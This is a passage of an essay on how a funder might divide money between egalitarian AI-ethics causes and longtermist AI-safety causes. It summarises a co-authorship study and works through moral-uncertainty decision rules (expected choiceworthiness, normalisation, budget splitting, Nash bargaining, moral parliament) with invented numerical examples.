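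Data centres are a harder case. Longview wants allied democracies to build much more computing power, so that no single country holds most of it and authoritarian rivals stay behind. AI Now objects to companies' demands for more energy for data centres, and says nobody can fight the technology oligarchy without rejecting the industry's pursuit of ever larger AI. Both oppose concentrated power, but a campaign for a large new data centre in Europe would set their supporters against each other.

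### Whether the researchers work together

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check which papers belonged to either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both.

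They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. Their main result was that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because it includes the collaborations inside both fields, while each field's figure includes only its own and those between the fields. For every collaboration between the fields, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9 were within a field.

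That arithmetic works only if the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record, who were 51% of the authors in the network. The 83.1% therefore applies only to specialists. They do favor co-authors in their own field, since about half of their collaborations would have been within one field if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field. But many of the other authors have published on both subjects, or at least used the vocabulary of both.

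Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they interpret as evidence that contact depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. A clearer sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

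The study supports the impression that the two communities have separate social circles. It is weaker evidence about whether they want the same things, because people can reach the same conclusion without writing papers together, and co-authors can disagree about what matters most. Not all AI safety researchers are longtermists, and few AI ethics papers defend a theory of equality. The study also covers computer science conferences, but many of the people who design taxes, draft laws or organise workers publish elsewhere or not at all.

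Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They describe the familiar complaint about distraction, as well as an engineer's objection that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. That objection is about methods, so two people could disagree about it even if they ranked every outcome the same way.

### Separating values from habits

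Organisations' budgets have a similar weakness as evidence, because they reflect history as well as values. Humanity AI's five priorities (the arts, labour, democracy, education and security) closely match the fields its members already supported. A foundation with forty years of experience in education and no computer scientists will probably fund schools even if its trustees are very worried about secret loyalties. This might explain why Humanity AI's first grants do not obviously address military AI, which relational egalitarians have good reason to rank high.

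Longview, a longtermist funder, can't fund organisations operating in Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where many people are extremely poor and governments could misuse AI weapons. It also doesn't accept proposals that are partisan or aim to influence elections, though winning an election may be the surest way to tax AI profits. The lack of such grants is therefore weak evidence of how much its staff care about poor people.

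Two funders with the same values might also divide the work. If ten large foundations already pay for research on jobs and inequality, a newcomer who cares equally about inequality and coups should probably spend everything on coups. Longview asked for proposals that don't focus on existing inequalities. It may have reasoned this way, or it may believe that existing inequalities matter less, and its published criteria fit both explanations.

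A funder could distinguish between them with a fairly cheap experiment. Programme officers from Longview, the Future of Life Institute and several Humanity AI foundations could privately rank the same fifty proposals, assuming that each proposal would otherwise get no money and that no legal restrictions applied. Their training would still influence their answers, but inherited programmes and other donors' budgets would matter much less. If the rankings correlated at close to 0.9, the funder could trust either side's favourites. At 0.5, it would do better to look for compromises. At zero or below, the officers would share a stated cause but agree little about which work to fund.

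## Choosing under moral uncertainty, with worked numbers

A funder who isn't sure whether egalitarians or longtermists are right still has to decide how to spend the money. Philosophers have proposed several rules for making this decision, and they can lead to different choices. In the following invented example, a funder has three options, each of which could use the whole budget.

| Option | Egalitarian score | Longtermist score |
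|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to very poor people | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Work on preventing misaligned AI | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Joint power-concentration intervention | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each view's scale runs from 0 for wasting the money to 1 for the best of the three options. Egalitarians give misalignment work 0.2 because it might save people alive now. The joint intervention is a single grant that both sides rate fairly highly. Safeguards on military AI might be such a grant, at least for relational egalitarians.

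A person's credence in a view is how likely they think it is to be correct. Let p be the funder's credence in the egalitarian view and 1 − p their credence in the longtermist one.

### Following the likelier view

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view one thinks most likely. A funder with 51% credence in the egalitarian view would choose cash transfers, and one with 49% would choose misalignment work. A funder following this rule would never choose the joint grant, because it isn't the best option on either view.

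MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the rule depends on how one counts theories. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much priority they give the worst off. Under the rule, she should follow utilitarianism, her favourite theory, even when all 98 versions agree that it is wrong. A funder could easily have 40% credence in longtermism and 20% in each of the telic, prioritarian and relational views. Longtermism would then be the favourite, even though the funder thinks some egalitarian view is probably right.

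Choosing the option most likely to be best avoids the counting problem but still ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone unsure whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, even though she is certain it's wrong. Similarly, a joint grant could be sensible even for a funder who was certain that something else was better.

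Johan Gustafsson, who once defended My Favourite Theory, argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that a series of choices made by this rule can turn out worse on every theory the person takes seriously than the opposite choices would have. Suppose winning the first of two funding rounds is worth 9 units to egalitarians or 1 to longtermists, and the values are reversed in the second round. If the funder's credence in the egalitarian view rises from 49% to 51% between the rounds, longtermists win the first and egalitarians win the second. Each side gets 1 unit, when the opposite choices would have given each of them 9.

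### Weighing credence by what is at stake

MacAskill and colleagues' preferred rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is correct. The funder multiplies each option's score on each view by their credence in the view, and adds the results:

- cash transfers: p
- misalignment work: 0.2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p
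- joint grant: 0.6p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.1p

At a credence of 50%, these come to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.65, so the funder should choose the joint grant. The joint grant is best when p is between about 0.43 and about 0.64. Misalignment work is best below that range, and cash transfers are best above it.

This calculation treats a score of 1 as equally important on both views. Many longtermists would reject that, because they think the future contains far more people than the present. If so, the funder should multiply all the longtermist scores by some number before adding. The table shows how this changes the result.

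| Weight on longtermist scores | Egalitarian credence at which the joint grant is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% to 15% |
| 1 | 43% to 64% |
| 10 | 88% to 95% |
| 100 | 98.7% to 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.87% to 99.94% |

If longtermist stakes count 1,000 times more, misalignment work beats the joint grant unless the funder's credence in the egalitarian view is above about 99.87%, so a funder who was 99% sure that egalitarians were right would still have to spend everything on misalignment. A weight of 1,000 is not extreme by longtermist standards. In the hypothetical coup grant, counting a possible million-year dictatorship added 500 times as many person-years of subjection as the twenty-year one.

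Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this sensitivity to improbable theories with enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate it with a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them anyway, because there are about 10^19 of them. Many people think she is making a mistake, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether she is.

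### Putting both views on one scale

One way to prevent the stakes on one view from deciding everything is to normalise the scores, which means stretching or shrinking each view's scale so that the two have an equal say. Forethought lists several methods and notes that philosophers don't agree on which is right, or even on whether values on different moral theories can be compared at all. Three of them give similar but not identical results when applied to the funder's options:

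- Setting the gap between the best option and a worthless one to 1 on each view, as the example does, makes the joint grant best between 43% and 64%.
- Setting the gap between the best and worst options to 1 makes it best between 38% and 58%.
- Giving the scores on each view the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, makes it best between 37% and 58%.

So a funder with 60% credence in the egalitarian view would choose the joint grant using the first method and cash transfers using the other two.

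Normalised scores can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth applicant wants money to help an AI company's chief executive escape oversight, and this scores 0 on the egalitarian view and −1 on the longtermist one. The other three options are better on both views. But if the funder normalises by the gap between the best and worst scores, adding this application doubles the longtermist range and only slightly increases the egalitarian one. The joint grant is then best when the funder's credence in the egalitarian view is between 27% and 47%, so a funder at 50% switches to cash transfers because of an application they would never fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same problem with a grantmaker who receives a proposal for pointless experiments on rats. They propose setting the scale using only options that aren't worse on every view than some other option.

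If longtermists are right that their grants matter 1,000 times more, even careful normalising discards that information by giving both views an equal say. A funder who has no idea how to compare the stakes can defend equal scales more easily than one who has an idea but dislikes its implications.

### Splitting the budget between worldviews

Many donors faced with this choice would give some money to each side. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defended a version of this in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Some comparisons between causes, he writes, depend on very debatable questions, such as how much chickens matter compared with people. His approach is to support several worldviews, each with its own causes, instead of putting everything into the most promising one.

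Karnofsky's reasons for the split were strong uncertainty about which worldview is most reasonable and diminishing returns within each one. He didn't rely on the reason investors have for holding many stocks, pointing out that a donor who fails to do any good doesn't go bankrupt and so can take risks. He also compared the split to an agreement that people might make before knowing whose values would prevail, and argued that working in several areas keeps options open.

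In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed setting each worldview's share of capital by its credence, the total value at stake according to that worldview, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews. At the time, Open Philanthropy expected to give longtermist work at least half of its available capital.

In the invented example, splitting the budget evenly between the two specialists gives an egalitarian score of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and a longtermist score of 0.5 × 0.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. The joint grant scores the same on the egalitarian view (0.6) and higher on the longtermist one (0.7), so a funder considering an even split should choose the joint grant.

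A joint grant that scored (0.5, 0.45) would fail this test because the split is better on both views, even though the grant may seem robust because it does about half as much good as the best option on each view.

The test works for uneven splits too. If a fraction s of the budget goes to cash transfers and the rest to misalignment work, the result is (0.2 + 0.8s, 1 − s). A grant with egalitarian score E and longtermist score L can improve on these splits only if

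L + 1.25E > 1.25

The left-hand side is 1.45 for the joint grant and about 1.08 for the weaker one. Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness will never choose an option below the straight line between two others, whatever their credences and however they compare the stakes. A funder can therefore rule out some joint grants without settling either question.

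A grant that passes the test needn't receive the whole budget. Giving 80% to cash transfers and 20% to misalignment work would yield (0.84, 0.2), which egalitarians prefer to spending everything on the joint grant. But giving 60% to cash transfers and 40% to the joint grant would yield (0.84, 0.28), which is just as good for egalitarians and better for longtermists.

### Adding up the scores of different grants

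In the example, the joint intervention is one grant with two scores. People who call power concentration a shared priority often have several grants in mind, so they may credit the cause with a score that no single grant has.

Suppose a campaign for capital taxes scores (0.7, 0.2) and audits for secret loyalties score (0.2, 0.8). If the funder judges the cause by the better grant on each view, the cause scores (0.7, 0.8) and wins under expected choiceworthiness at any credence between about 29% and 73%.

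But the funder can't buy (0.7, 0.8) with this budget. Spending it all on taxes gives (0.7, 0.2), and spending it all on audits gives (0.2, 0.8). Spending half on each gives (0.45, 0.5), which is worse than the (0.6, 0.5) from splitting the money between cash transfers and misalignment work. The funder would have given up a quarter of the egalitarian value and gained nothing for longtermists.

Neither grant is the best choice at any credence. The audits do as well as misalignment work on the egalitarian view and worse on the longtermist one. The taxes are worse than putting 62.5% of the budget into cash transfers and the rest into misalignment work, which gives (0.7, 0.375).

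The same mistake would justify almost any cause with a broad enough label. "Making the world better" includes both cash transfers and misalignment work, so by this method it would score (1.0, 1.0) and beat power concentration on both views.

A defender of the cause could suggest funding both grants in full, which would score (0.9, 1.0) because each grant also does a little for the other view. But this would cost twice as much, and the same money spent on the two specialists would score (1.2, 1.0).

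A better defence is that taxes and audits complement each other. Preventing a coup can keep the tax-funded dividends going, so spending half the budget on each might achieve more than (0.45, 0.5). The effect would have to be large to change the verdict. Halving a 2% yearly risk of a coup makes twenty years of dividends worth about 10% more. Even if spending half the budget on audits halved the risk, which is a very generous assumption, the egalitarian value of the taxes would rise from 0.35 to 0.385 and the total from 0.45 to about 0.49, still well below 0.6.

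A single grant could score (0.7, 0.8), but someone would have to show that the same money produced both effects, by describing what the grantee would do and why egalitarians and longtermists should each want it.

### Bargaining between the views

Some philosophers think a person who is unsure between two views should do whatever advocates of those views would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work this out using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from a deal. Applied to the funder's choice, the best option is the one that maximises

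(E − e)^p × (L − l)^(1 − p)

where E and L are the option's scores, and e and l are what each side would get without an agreement. An option that gives either side nothing beyond its fallback scores zero, so the formula favours compromises. It also doesn't matter whether longtermists measure value in ones or in thousands, because multiplying all their scores and their fallback by 1,000 leaves the order of the options unchanged.

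If the money would be wasted without a deal, both fallbacks are 0. The joint grant then beats every other option and every mixture when credence in the egalitarian view is between about 39% and 60%. At 80%, the best choice is to split the money equally between the joint grant and cash transfers, whereas maximising normalised expected choiceworthiness would mean spending it all on cash transfers.

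These results depend on the fallbacks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the theories then bargain. With equal credences, each side could fall back on spending its own half, so the fallback would be the even split, (0.6, 0.5). Spending everything on the joint grant would then give egalitarians no gain, so they would have no reason to accept it.

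Real funders can make a similar deal. Suppose egalitarian and longtermist foundations have $7 million each, and the scores apply to the combined $14 million. The longtermists should then, by the Nash formula, put all their money into the joint grant, and the egalitarians should put in $5 million and spend the other $2 million on cash transfers. The result is about (0.66, 0.6), which is better for both than acting separately.

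The two foundations could easily miss this deal. By egalitarian standards, a million dollars does only 60% as much good in the joint grant as in cash transfers, and by longtermist standards it does only 70% as much good as in misalignment work. If each foundation compares the joint grant with its own favourite, both will reject it. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes a plan under which each worldview's budget would have its own standards for grants. To make this deal, a funder organised that way would have to let one budget pay on condition that the other did too. The agreement would also have to be binding, since each side would do better if only the other paid for the joint grant.

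Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two objections to using the Nash formula for moral uncertainty. The first is that the formula can rate a gamble as highly as a split budget. If cash transfers and misalignment work were the only options, and each view's fallback were the option it liked less, a funder with 60% credence in the egalitarian view would give 60% of the money to cash transfers and the rest to misalignment work. But by the formula, it would be just as good to stake the whole budget on a lottery with a 60% chance of funding cash transfers. Most people who want to split their giving would not be equally happy with the lottery.

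The second objection is that the answer depends on which decisions one considers together. In the two funding rounds, a funder with equal credences who bargained over each round separately would split each budget evenly or toss a coin, and each side could expect 5 units. Bargaining over both rounds at once would let each side concede the round that mattered less to it, and each would get 9. A foundation that wants a good compromise should therefore look at a year's grants together.

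In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

### Holding a moral parliament

Newberry and Ord compare a morally uncertain person to a parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom (2009), who was working on the idea with Ord, described it as a metaphor that probably points in the right direction but isn't exactly correct. Longtermists can't get more delegates by claiming that more is at stake, so the parliament is much less vulnerable to fanaticism.

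The result depends on the voting system. Under simple majority rule, a view with 51 of 100 delegates would always win. Newberry and Ord prefer a system in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small party can then affect the outcome, so larger parties have a reason to offer it concessions.

Suppose 40 delegates are egalitarians and 60 are longtermists. If they all vote for their favourite option, there is a 40% chance of cash transfers and a 60% chance of misalignment work, which gives egalitarians an expected score of 0.52 and longtermists 0.6. Both parties would do better by voting for the joint grant. The same is true whenever egalitarians have between 30 and 50 delegates.

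If 60 delegates are egalitarians, 40 are longtermists, and each votes for their favourite, the outcome scores 0.68 for egalitarians and 0.4 for longtermists. The egalitarians would not agree to a deal in which all 100 delegates vote for the joint grant. They might accept one in which 70 vote for the joint grant and 30 for cash transfers, which raises the scores to 0.72 and 0.49.

Such a lottery could still end with an option that hardly anyone supported. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates negotiate as if there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes then wins. This works only if the delegates don't know the real rule, which is possible because they are imaginary. Here, the joint grant would win with 70 votes, and the egalitarians would get 0.6, which is less than the 0.68 they could have expected without a deal.

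A parliament can also have more than two parties, which suits a funder who takes several egalitarian views seriously. Newberry and Ord warn that majority votes can then go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. But there is a winner among the eleven interventions that neither side opposes. If prioritarians, relational egalitarians and longtermists each had a third of the delegates and voted by their high, medium and low rankings, safeguards on military AI would beat each of the other ten. This vote excludes cash transfers and misalignment work, either of which might have won.

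### Diminishing returns, neglect and uncertain scores

The calculations so far assume that half the money does half the good. But the first grants in a field often go to the best projects, and later ones achieve less. Suppose the good each option does is proportional to the square root of its funding, so half the budget does about 71% as much good as all of it. An even split between the specialists then gives about (0.85, 0.71), which is better on both views than spending everything on the joint grant. Dividing the budget equally among all three options is better still, at about (1.04, 0.98).

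How much this matters depends on how much the funder has to spend. A donor giving $1 million in cash to people who need it can't noticeably reduce their number, so halving the grant would roughly halve the good it did. But the same donor might fund every competent team working on some safeguard against coups and have money left over. Large foundations therefore have more reason to spread their spending than small donors do.

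Diminishing returns don't fix the problem with the added-up score. Under the same square-root rule, spending half the budget on capital taxes and half on loyalty audits scores about 0.64 for egalitarians and 0.71 for longtermists. That is as good for longtermists as the split between the specialists, but still worse for egalitarians.

Neglect can strengthen the case for the joint grant by making the alternatives less attractive. If other funders had already paid for the best misalignment projects, extra money for that work might achieve only half as much, and its score would fall to (0.1, 0.5). The joint grant would then beat misalignment work on both views, and on the original scale it would be the best option at any credence in the egalitarian view below about 64%. But a field can also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case the joint grant's own score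 might be too high.

The scores may be the weakest part of the calculation. For example, longtermists disagree about the value of work on power concentration compared with work on misalignment. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that there is far more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely, and names reducing human concentration of power as a promising way to improve it. But he isn't confident that such work should take priority, because it may be harder to make progress on.

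A longtermist persuaded of the joint grant's value might score it 1.0 and misalignment work 0.7. The joint grant would then be the best choice at any credence in the egalitarian view below about 71%. A longtermist who thought nobody knew how to prevent concentration of power might score the joint grant 0.3, in which case it would fail the split-budget test and never be the best choice.

The joint grant has little room for error even on the original scores. If it achieves less than about 86% of what the funder expects on both views, some split between the specialists is better on both. If the grant would either work as well as the funder expects or do an equal amount of harm, a chance of harm above about 7% would be enough to put it below that threshold.

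The specialists' scores are also uncertain, some more than others. Researchers can measure what people do with cash within a year or two, but nobody can observe the coups that a safeguard prevents. Funders should therefore suspect that a very high estimate for a safeguard partly reflects luck or enthusiasm, and lower it.

This uncertainty also makes research more valuable. Suppose the joint grant has a 50% chance of scoring 1.3, twice its average, and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. A funder with equal credence in the two views who has to choose now should still fund it, because its expected score is 0.65, compared with 0.6 for misalignment work. But if a study could show in advance whether the grant would work, the funder could choose the grant if it would and misalignment work if it wouldn't. The average score would rise to 0.95, so the study would be worth buying even if it cost 30%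 of the budget.
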